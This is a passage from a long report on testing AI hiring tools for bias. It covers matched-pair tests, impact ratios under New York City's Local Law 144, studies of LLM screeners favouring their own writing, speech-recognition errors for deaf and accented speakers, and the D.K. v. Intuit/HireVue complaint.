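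McNemar's test can't detect whether a rewrite changed the content as well as the style. If the hedged versions really did claim less, the statistic would still be 24, but marking them down would have been justified.

### From a style penalty to a gap between groups

The 0.70 compares two versions of the same answers, so it is not an impact ratio, which compares groups of people. For impact ratios, US agencies have long used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant.

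Suppose that half of group A hedges and a fifth of group B does, and that the groups are otherwise equally good. Group A's pass rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 42% = 51%, and group B's is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%. The impact ratio is 51/56.4 = 0.90, which is above four-fifths. An auditor who compared only the two groups' pass rates would miss that the software lowers the pass rate of candidates who hedge by 18 percentage points.

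The reason is that the gap between the groups equals the style penalty multiplied by the difference in how often they hedge. Here that is 18 points × 0.3 = 5.4 points. Most of the harm falls within each group, on hedgers compared with people of the same sex or race who speak plainly. The impact ratio changes as the shares change:

| Share of group A that hedges | Share of group B that hedges | Pass rates (A, B) | Impact ratio |
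|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 51%, 51% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 20% | 51%, 56.4% | 0.90 |
| 67% | 0% | 48%, 60% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0% | 42%, 60% | 0.70 |

Even if nobody in group B hedged, two-thirds of group A would have to hedge before the ratio fell to the four-fifths line. Actual differences between groups may be far smaller. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a count of hedges in job interviews that found 22.1 per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men. If software deducted a fixed number of points per hedge, the average woman would lose about 9% more points than the average man, which would hardly show in an audit by sex.

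The gap is even harder to detect in a small sample. With 200 people in each group, the difference between 51% and 56.4% could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 650 people in each group for a gap of that size to be statistically significant. With 200 answers, the matched-pair test detected the penalty that caused the gap.

Small gaps can also build up over several stages. Suppose each of three screening rounds passes 60% of plain speakers and 42% of hedgers, independently of the other rounds. Then 21.6% of plain speakers and 7.4% of hedgers pass all three. That comes to 14.5% of group A and 18.8% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.77, which is below four-fifths even though the ratio in each round is above 0.9.

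A group audit is still useful because a matched-pair test covers only the feature the tester thought of. The audit captures the combined effect of all features, including ones nobody suspected, though it can't show which one is responsible.

The four-fifths rule may not last in federal law. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal opinions, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The impact ratio would remain in use either way, because New York City has written it into its own rules.

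### The audit New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the calculation. If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and uses the share of each category that scored above it, called the scoring rate, in place of the selection rate. The employer must publish the rates, the ratios and the number of applicants in each category, and must tell candidates who live in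 the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

This audit compares groups, so it has the blind spot described above. The employer in the worked example could publish its 0.90 without anyone learning about hedging. The audit also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it wouldn't show that a tool marked down people who stammer. And the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool measures anything the job requires.

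Scoring rates can also miss differences among the highest scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. Both groups have the same scoring rate, so the impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires no specific action after an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to frequent questions from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One of the invented examples in the city's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have a scoring rate of 25%, against 75% for Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local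 Law 144. However, the ratio is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had, it would have been 0.44. The city sets no standard for statistical significance, and it lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools don't have to be audited, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Consumer Reports' *New Research* observes that companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. The rule also leaves out software that only transcribes interviews. If a recruiter reads the transcripts and makes the decision, nobody has to check whether the software makes more mistakes with some accents than others.

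New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak so far. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. The Comptroller found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed companies' compliance inaccurately. This may change, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

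### What pooled results hid in the pymetrics data

The city also allows an audit to combine data from several employers, even if, according to its FAQ, they used the tool to fill different types of job. Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, have shown how much combining data can conceal. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

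When the researchers pooled all the applications, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They flagged a position if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Without the correction, the figures would have been 17.6% and 8.5%.

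The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-favoured group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the effect with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job, the tool might recommend 70 Black and 50 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1, even though the ratio in finance is 0.6.

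These results are about race and games, and the researchers didn't measure communication style. They also didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so an adverse impact here doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers think this makes their counts too low, since it excluded some positions and left many affected applicants uncounted, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

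The findings are a good reason to test software as employers use it. pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. But applicants to a particular job can differ from the people in the training data, so a constraint that holds for the training data may not hold for the applicants.

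The same records also offer evidence about what happens when many employers buy from one vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% all ten times, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline's correspondence study, repeated rejections matched chance almost exactly. Bommasani and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a shared vendor shuts the same people out repeatedly. Part of the difference may arise because Kline's invented applicants were equally qualified by design, whereas real applicants differ in ability and any set of employers would reject weaker ones more often. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. A style penalty in one vendor's product could similarly hurt a candidate's applications to many employers.

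An employer therefore can't rely much on the fact that a tool has passed an audit. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, says that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, not the vendor. The employer can ask the vendor for results by position, but a small employer's numbers will often be too low to be meaningful, and New York doesn't let auditors guess applicants' race or sex to fill in missing data. A matched-pair test needs neither demographic data nor many applicants, so an employer can run 200 pairs for a job with only ten applicants.

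## Testing how applications and messages are read

Most employers first encounter candidates through text, so written applications are a natural place to start matched-pair testing. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor text it generated, is an obvious thing to test for. An employer can introduce it by accident by screening applications with the same model that some applicants used to write them.

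### Whether LLMs prefer their own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before LLMs came into wide use. They deleted the summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves, and had seven LLMs each write a replacement from the rest of the résumé, leaving the jobs, education and skills unchanged. Because LLM evaluators tend to favour longer text, the researchers kept the new summaries to a typical human length of 32 to 84 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, shown in random order, and picked the stronger.

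All seven models picked their own summaries more often. That could be fair if LLMs write better summaries, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways.

The first was a regression that controlled for the summaries' length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still had a self-preference of 67% to 82%, which is the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 82%, which means it picked its own about 91% of the time and the human's 9%. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had a gap of 28%, and a tiny Llama model that the researchers added for comparison had none.

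As the other control, eighteen people recruited online compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries, even when the people thought the human-written one was better. This is the best evidence that quality doesn't explain the preference, but only three people judged each type of pair, and they weren't chosen for hiring experience. The regression is also limited because word counts and tone scores can't measure some aspects of quality, such as whether a summary opens with the most relevant achievement.

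The evaluators also saw only the two summaries, with no work history and no job to fill, so style probably counted for more than it would in real screening.

Many applicants use an LLM to polish their own writing, so Xu and colleagues also had the models revise the human summaries. The preference was generally weaker, but most models still favoured the version they had revised.

The models did not consistently prefer their own summaries to another LLM's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own, and Llama showed little preference. A candidate who uses a different LLM from the one doing the screening may therefore be at a much smaller disadvantage than one who uses none.

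### What the preference does to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting. In each run, they took five people from one occupation and entered each person twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's. The evaluator chose four finalists from the ten résumés. Without bias, an average of two finalists would have had human summaries. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations.

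They report that candidates who used the evaluator's LLM were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If 60% is a relative increase, the LLM's summaries took about 2.5 of the four places on the shortlist. If it is the difference between two rates, which is how the researchers use "more likely" in the pairwise tests, they took more than three.

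The simulation assumes that half the applicants use the same model as the employer and the other half use no AI. Real applicants use many different tools, and most can't know which one the employer has. The simulation also assumes that every human-written résumé has an equally qualified rival, since both résumés describe the same person. In a real pool, differences in experience would decide some of the places regardless of style. The LLM also picks the finalists alone, with no recruiter reviewing the applicants who just missed out.

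*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier work on 2026 models. For each of ten jobs, the researchers had 11 LLMs write cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The researchers included no human-written letters, so they couldn't check whether newer models still mark down human writing.

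Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, scored 0.45 points above average when evaluators read only the letter, but 0.12 points above average when they also read the CV. With the CV attached, models also showed little preference for their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the most, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

Small differences in score can still change who gets through. Pagan and colleagues ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV alone, then added letters and counted how many of the top 25 lost their places to candidates from the bottom 25. When everyone used the same LLM, about 8% lost their places, because the two halves were close and scores vary from run to run. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 7.3% did, or nearly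 two in 25. The choice of writing tool therefore displaced at most about as many of the stronger candidates as the existing noise did.

The researchers think the harm falls on poorer applicants, who can't pay for the leading models and so run a small one on a laptop. This seems doubtful, because the leading chatbots have free versions that are much easier to use. People who write their own letters, or use AI only lightly, are more likely to lose out.

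Researchers also disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues suspect that LLMs recognise their own text, and they found that telling a model to ignore who wrote a summary reduced the bias without removing it. Pagan and colleagues found that a few measurable features explained nearly all the differences between writers. The most important was how closely a letter matched the job advert, followed by how easy it was to read. Both could be right, since Xu's team compared human text with LLM text and Pagan's studied only LLM text. If measurable features are the cause, an employer can test for them by submitting the same application with and without phrases from the advert.

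LLM evaluators can also react to a candidate's opinions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested LLM screeners on résumés that differed only in the attitude to AI they expressed. The screeners most consistently favoured AI-related content, including for jobs that weren't mainly about AI, and penalised scepticism, even though the sceptical candidates wrote professionally about checking AI's work and keeping people accountable.

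### Whether clearer writing gets people hired

All these experiments used hypothetical hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025) reports a randomised trial in a real market. The 480,948 participants had signed up to a large online labour platform in June and July 2021. As they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés, a random half got software that underlined mistakes and suggested corrections. The software was not an LLM chatbot and couldn't write a profile for them.

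Many people never finished signing up, so the main analysis covers the 194,700 whose profiles the platform approved. Those with the software made 5% fewer errors per word. In their first month, 3.34% of them found work, compared with 3.09% of the rest. This is an 8% increase (95% confidence interval about 3% to 13%), or one extra person hired for about every 400 with the software. People with the software applied for as many jobs as the others and asked for similar pay, so the difference came from how employers reacted to them.

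Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations. Under the signalling view, good writing is a sign of ability or care, so if software makes everyone's writing good, employers will hire worse workers and regret it. Under the clarity view, good writing helps an employer understand what a person can do, so the same software should improve hiring, or at least not make it worse.

The evidence favours clarity. Employers privately rated workers at the end of each contract, and those who had used the software were rated as highly as the others. Employers also hired them for as many hours and were just as likely to rehire them, even though their average hourly pay was 10% higher. The researchers attribute the higher pay to a change in who got hired.

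This means employers had been passing over people they would have been satisfied with, partly because of typos and grammar mistakes. Many of those people were writing in a second language. More than 80% of the participants lived in countries where English isn't the native language, and the software cut errors most for people from outside the main English-speaking countries.

This evidence has limits. Only about 6,300 people in the analysis found work, so a slight fall in satisfaction would be hard to detect. Two of the three researchers consult for the platform. Only half the newcomers got the help, and some of them may have been hired in place of people without it. In that case, giving it to everyone would produce fewer extra hires than the trial suggests.

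### When polished writing stops telling employers anything

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it stands for. A cover letter written for a particular job can work this way, because writing one takes less time and effort for someone who understands the job. An LLM removes most of that work for everyone.

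In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with a price and a written proposal. They used an LLM to measure how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before LLMs, a one-standard-deviation increase in fit raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to prefer better-fitted proposals, because these took more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

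After LLMs spread, employers gave much less attention to how well a proposal fitted the job, and this fit no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert used the older data to build a model of the market, then simulated it without any written signals to estimate who would lose. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because abler workers tend to charge more, so they are hired less when employers choose on price, and partly because reputation and the other facts visible to employers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers as a group were about as well off as before because they paid less for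 weaker work.

These results come from a simulation, not a count of who got hired. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform's introduction of the AI tool in April 2023. Only subscribers to certain plans could use it, so those without access served as a comparison group. They had data on 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs, and measured how much of a job post's distinctive vocabulary appeared in each letter.

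The tool made letters match the job post much more closely, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. Most users didn't edit the result, and more than three-quarters of the letters were sent within a minute. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, but that estimate didn't hold up in the researchers' robustness checks.

The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. The link with replies weakened by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. Even so, it seems that people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them because employers couldn't tell which letters had taken work. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted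 the letters most.

Employers looked at reputation instead. The link between their replies and the platform's reputation score, which reflects a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. That helps workers with a long record and hurts newcomers, however good they are.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs filled, or the share completed. This doesn't settle whether Galdin and Silbert's simulation is right, because the share of jobs filled in the simulation also barely moved, falling by 1.5%, while the mix of people hired changed a lot. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large fall in the ability of the people hired. But the data cover only about five months after the launch, on a platform where employers could use reviews in place of letters. Employers hiring first-time job seekers may have nothing comparable.

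#### Who gains and who loses

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that whether AI makes applications less informative depends on whether it helps experts or novices more. In the paper's model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and chance. The employer sees only the total and has to guess the writer's expertise from it.

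For example, suppose that across applicants expertise has a variance of 1, chance a variance of 1 and the AI boost a variance of 0.25. Effort adds no variance because every applicant in the model ends up choosing the same amount. Let *c* be the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if experts gain more from AI. With AI, an employer can infer a share (1 + *c*)² / (2.25 + 2*c*) of the variation in expertise from the pitch. Without AI, the share is 1/2.

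| Who gains most from AI | *c* | Share of variation in expertise that the pitch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 50% |
| Gains unrelated to expertise | 0 | 44% |
| Novices | −0.25 | 32% |
| Experts | +0.25 | 57% |

If AI helps novices more than experts, the two groups' pitches become more similar and employers learn less from them. If it helps experts more, the pitches become easier to tell apart. In theory, employers could also learn from pitches if AI helped novices so much that they wrote better ones than experts, since a brilliant pitch would then be a bad sign.

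Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors guessed how expert the writers were. On average, AI increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier checks, such as background investigations. Overall, novices gained slightly more from AI than experts did, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.072). Among people from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and evaluators judged the group more accurately when its members had AI.

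The same thing may explain why the Wiles trial found no harm while employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting letters. AI can help a person who knows the work but writes awkward English show what they know, which also helps the employer. It doesn't help the employer when it supplies the apparent interest and understanding, because a person who has neither can now send the same letter. The people most likely to lose out are capable applicants who used to stand out by writing careful applications and have no reviews or work history to show instead.

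Employers who still want a written application can ask for facts that an LLM wouldn't have, such as what the candidate did on a specific project and who can confirm it. Marking down text because it looks machine-written is worse, because it would penalize the second-language experts for whom AI made screening more accurate, as well as some people who wrote without AI.

### Self-promotion and layout

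AI can improve a candidate's wording, but it works from what the candidate tells it, and men and women describe the same performance differently. For *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (2022), the economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler gave people a maths and science test, then asked them to rate how well they had done. The participants knew that employers might use the ratings to decide whom to hire and what to pay. On a scale of 0 to 100, men rated themselves 61 on average and women 46, although the women had done just as well. The gap remained when participants learned their exact scores, so not knowing how they had done can't explain it.

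An employer who asks applicants to rate their own skills will therefore tend to favour men even if it reads every answer in the same way. A matched-pair test wouldn't detect this, because the problem is in the question and each version of a pair would be scored fairly on its wording. Asking for the test result instead would have removed the gap between the men and women in this experiment.

Candidates also worry about layout, including fonts and templates. None of the experiments above varied it, and Xu and colleagues compared plain paragraphs. Screening software often extracts the text of a résumé before scoring it, so the look of a two-column design may matter less than whether the software reads the columns in the right order. An employer can test this by submitting the same résumé in several layouts and comparing the extracted text and the scores. If a recruiter reads the original file,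 that needs a separate test, because the recruiter can react to design features missing from the extracted text.

### What employers make of social media

Employers learn some things about candidates from material that wasn't addressed to them, such as social media posts. Baker, Grimm and Ofek-Shanny (2024), in *To be or not to be on social media*, paid 1,500 members of the US public and 500 people with hiring experience to rate invented applicants for a junior management job in hospitality. Each evaluator saw six applicants, each with a randomly generated CV and a table of information that seemed to come from their social media accounts. The table included common hashtags, favourite Facebook groups and a report on grammar and tone.

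The table below gives the average change in rating, on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with an applicant whose social media was pleasant and unremarkable.

| What the evaluator saw | General public | Experienced recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealing content | −1.94 | −1.65 |
| No social media account found | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Signs of mental health problems | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Two-year gap in employment | −0.29 | −0.32 |

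The unappealing content was fairly mild. These applicants used hashtags like #gaming, followed pages like "I Hate Monday Mornings", had poor grammar and were sometimes rude. The penalty was about as large as the effect of having nine fewer years of experience. Because all these features appeared together, the penalty for rudeness, which a hotel manager might reasonably be expected to avoid, can't be separated from the penalty for playing video games.

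Candidates can't protect themselves by staying off social media. Having no account counted against candidates about as much as lacking a bachelor's degree, and more than signs of mental illness did. Evaluators who used social media judged a missing account more harshly. Baker and colleagues suspect that people take it as a sign that someone has something to hide. But an employer could also fail to find an account because the candidate has a common name.

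The mental health result is also relevant to the US rule against asking about disability before a conditional offer, because a recruiter can come across the same information in a candidate's hashtags without asking.

The experiment probably overstates how much social media matters in ordinary hiring. It showed the information to every evaluator, whereas a busy recruiter may never look, and the evaluators rated applicants without having to work with the person they chose. But two groups of evaluators gave similar results more than a year apart, so the penalties are unlikely to be due to chance. Baker and colleagues also cite field experiments in which employers called some applicants back less often depending on the ethnicity or appearance their profiles revealed.

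### Messages, pay requests and reviews

On a freelance platform, the conversation before an offer often takes the place of an interview. There is much less evidence about how a candidate's manner affects hiring at this stage. Wiles and colleagues cite a study by Hong, Peng, Burtch and Huang (2021), who found that workers who sent employers polite direct messages were more likely to get the job, but that typos weakened the effect of politeness. If so, a candidate who makes more typos because they are writing in a second language could be as polite as a native speaker and benefit less from it.

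None of these researchers measured the effect of reply speed or of asking questions about the process. Both are plausible sources of bias. A slow reply may mean that the candidate is at work, asleep in another time zone or looking after a child. Employers can't easily run matched-pair tests on live conversations, but they can give recruiters the same transcript with different timestamps, or with and without a question about the interview format.

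Evidence on pay is better, though it comes from a form, not chat. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Nina Roussille (2024) studied Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where candidates state the salary they want and companies respond with offers. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés, and companies offered them 2.2% less. Once she accounted for what candidates had asked for, the gap in offers disappeared. In 2018 the site began filling in some candidates' salary boxes with the median offer to similar people, and the gaps in both requests and offers closed. Women who asked for more didn't get fewer offers.

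That last result differs from older laboratory work by Hannah Riley Bowles, Linda Babcock and Lei Lai (2007), in which people who read about job candidates penalised women more than men for trying to negotiate. The setting may explain the difference. Everyone on Hired.com has to name a salary, so a woman who does so isn't breaking any expectation, whereas a candidate who raises pay in a chat has chosen to bring it up. A platform where pay is discussed only in private messages is closer to the laboratory case, but these studies don't show how large the penalty would be there.

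Through reviews, one employer's impression of a worker can influence the next employer. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, summarise a study by Hannák and colleagues (2017) of the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr. On TaskRabbit, women received fewer reviews than men with equivalent experience, and Black workers received worse ratings. On Fiverr, Black workers received worse ratings and fewer reviews. The data are about ten years old, and a gap in ratings alone doesn't prove bias, because researchers can't see how well each job went. A simulated teamwork task by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2020), which Sühr and colleagues also cite, avoids this problem. When a male and a female co-worker performed equally badly, the woman got the worse evaluation.

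These findings concern scores and the number of reviews, so they don't show whether clients describe equally good work differently, for example by calling one person "brilliant" and another "friendly", or whether an LLM that summarises reviews would repeat such differences. A platform could test the LLM by swapping the names and pronouns in real reviews and comparing the summaries. The question matters more now that AI has made cover letters less useful, because employers on Freelancer.com rely more on reputation scores, which are built from reviews.

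## Testing how interview answers are scored from their words

In an asynchronous video interview, the employer's system often scores a transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Candidates can reread a cover letter before sending it, but they may never see this transcript.

### From recording to score

In a typical system, software transcribes the recorded answer, and an LLM marks it using the question, the transcript and a written scale. The system combines the marks and either ranks the candidates or compares their results with a pass mark. Some products split the scoring into two steps. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), HireVue can use one AI system to interpret the transcript and another to turn that interpretation into scores for job skills.

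A transcript hides the candidate's face and voice from the scoring model. This is an advantage over scoring the audio, because some audio-scoring models mark speakers down for their accents (Schlosser, 2026, *Accent bias*). But style can still change the score at every step.

| Step | How a candidate's manner can affect the score | How the employer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A deaf candidate misses a question without captions; one who stammers runs out of time | Have people with these disabilities try the interview |
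| Transcription | The software mishears an accent, or records a stammer as jumbled words | Score a person's transcript of the same recording |
| Scoring | The LLM takes hedges, dialect grammar or plain words for lack of skill | Score the same answer in two styles |
| Combining the marks | Small deductions push a candidate below the pass mark | Compare pass rates as well as average scores |

### When the software mishears

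Engineers measure transcription accuracy with the word error rate. They count the words the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person said.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so the main problem was pronunciation, not grammar or vocabulary.

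The ACLU cites a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That was ten times the error rate for hearing speakers, which implies a rate of about one word in 20 for the hearing group.

In *Lost in Transcription*, Dena Mujtaba and colleagues (2024) tested six leading speech recognition systems on recordings of people who stammer and on ordinary recordings with stammering added artificially, which kept the content the same. All six were less accurate on the stammered speech. Pauses, including the silent blocks in a stammer, can cause a different kind of error. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of the recordings they tested, and did so more often for speakers with longer silences.

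Accents were less of a problem for transcription in at least one set of interviews. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) used Whisper to transcribe interviews with Indian and British job seekers. When the researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand, most of the errors they found were in names of people, places and organisations, and the rest of the answer was largely intact. But the Indian participants were university students who reported professional fluency in English.

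Speech recognition software has improved since 2020, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current product will perform. They are more useful for choosing whose speech to test it on.

The error rate also doesn't reveal how much harm the errors do. Suppose a deaf applicant for the customer-service job describes a late parcel:

*"I didn't blame the courier. I checked the address, found our mistake and sent a replacement that afternoon."*

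The software writes:

*"I did blame the courier. I checked the dress, found a mistake and sent a replacement that afternoon."*

Three of the 18 words are wrong, an error rate of 17%. If the scale rewards taking responsibility for a customer's problem, an LLM might score the real answer 4 out of 5 but the transcript only 2, because the applicant now seems to have blamed somebody else. Three errors in words like "the" and "that" would also give an error rate of 17%, but the LLM would probably give that transcript the same score as a perfect one.

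Suppose the interview has five answers, each worth a 4, and the pass mark is an average of 3.5. If one answer is misheard so badly that it scores a 2, the average drops to 3.6. A second such answer lowers it to 3.2, and the applicant fails because of two missing consonants and a few other small errors.

The employer can use a matched-pair test to measure how much the software's transcription errors change a score. Someone used to the speaker's accent types out exactly what the person said, and the employer submits both this transcript and the software's version for scoring. The typist should keep the hedges and unusual grammar, because tidying them up would change the style as well. Repetitions need a separate test, since an LLM may treat even a perfectly accurate transcript of a stammer ("I, I, I checked") as muddled. If the product accepts only recordings, the employer will need the vendor's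 help.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025, the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. She says that Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, denied her a promotion after an interview on HireVue's platform.

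D.K. had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019, first answering customers' questions and then supporting a team of about 400 people who answered them. According to the ACLU, she earned a bonus each year, and customers who spoke to her by phone rated her highly. Her only low score was for how closely she followed a script on calls. Intuit's software produced that score, but it misrecognized her speech and reported departures from the script that she hadn't made. Her supervisors told her they couldn't fix the score, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

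Customers understood her well enough to give her good ratings. This is perhaps the most telling part of the complaint, because it suggests that her accent was a problem for the software and not for the work.

In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*, D.K. (2025) recalls joining Intuit's accessibility team in 2023 and warning its chair that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She heard nothing more. Her manager, who was on the hiring committee, then encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager post. She asked for a person to type captions during the interview. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option when she started, so she relied on the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words.

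The assessment took about three hours and had around a dozen video questions, mostly about handling staff. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. Six weeks later she received an email advising her to give more concise answers, project confidence and practise active listening.

Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, denied that Intuit used HireVue's AI assessment and told HR Dive that the complaint rests on "an inaccurate assumption about the technology". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

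Whether software scored D.K.'s answers is therefore in dispute. The ACLU describes what HireVue's platform can do, and D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that the feedback was automated. She has no transcript or score. If Friedman is right, the argument for transcription error fails, and a person may have judged her communication style instead. Her complaint about captions doesn't depend on who or what did the scoring.

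Explaining tax clearly is part of a manager's job, as Intuit could argue. But Intuit had several seasons of evidence about how well D.K. did that, which is better than a recorded interview with unreliable captions.

No outcome of D.K.'s case is public. Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, lists none on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. Business Law Today's 2026 overview, *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, describes only the filing. The EEOC keeps charges confidential, so a dismissal or private settlement might not become known.

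### Hedged answers

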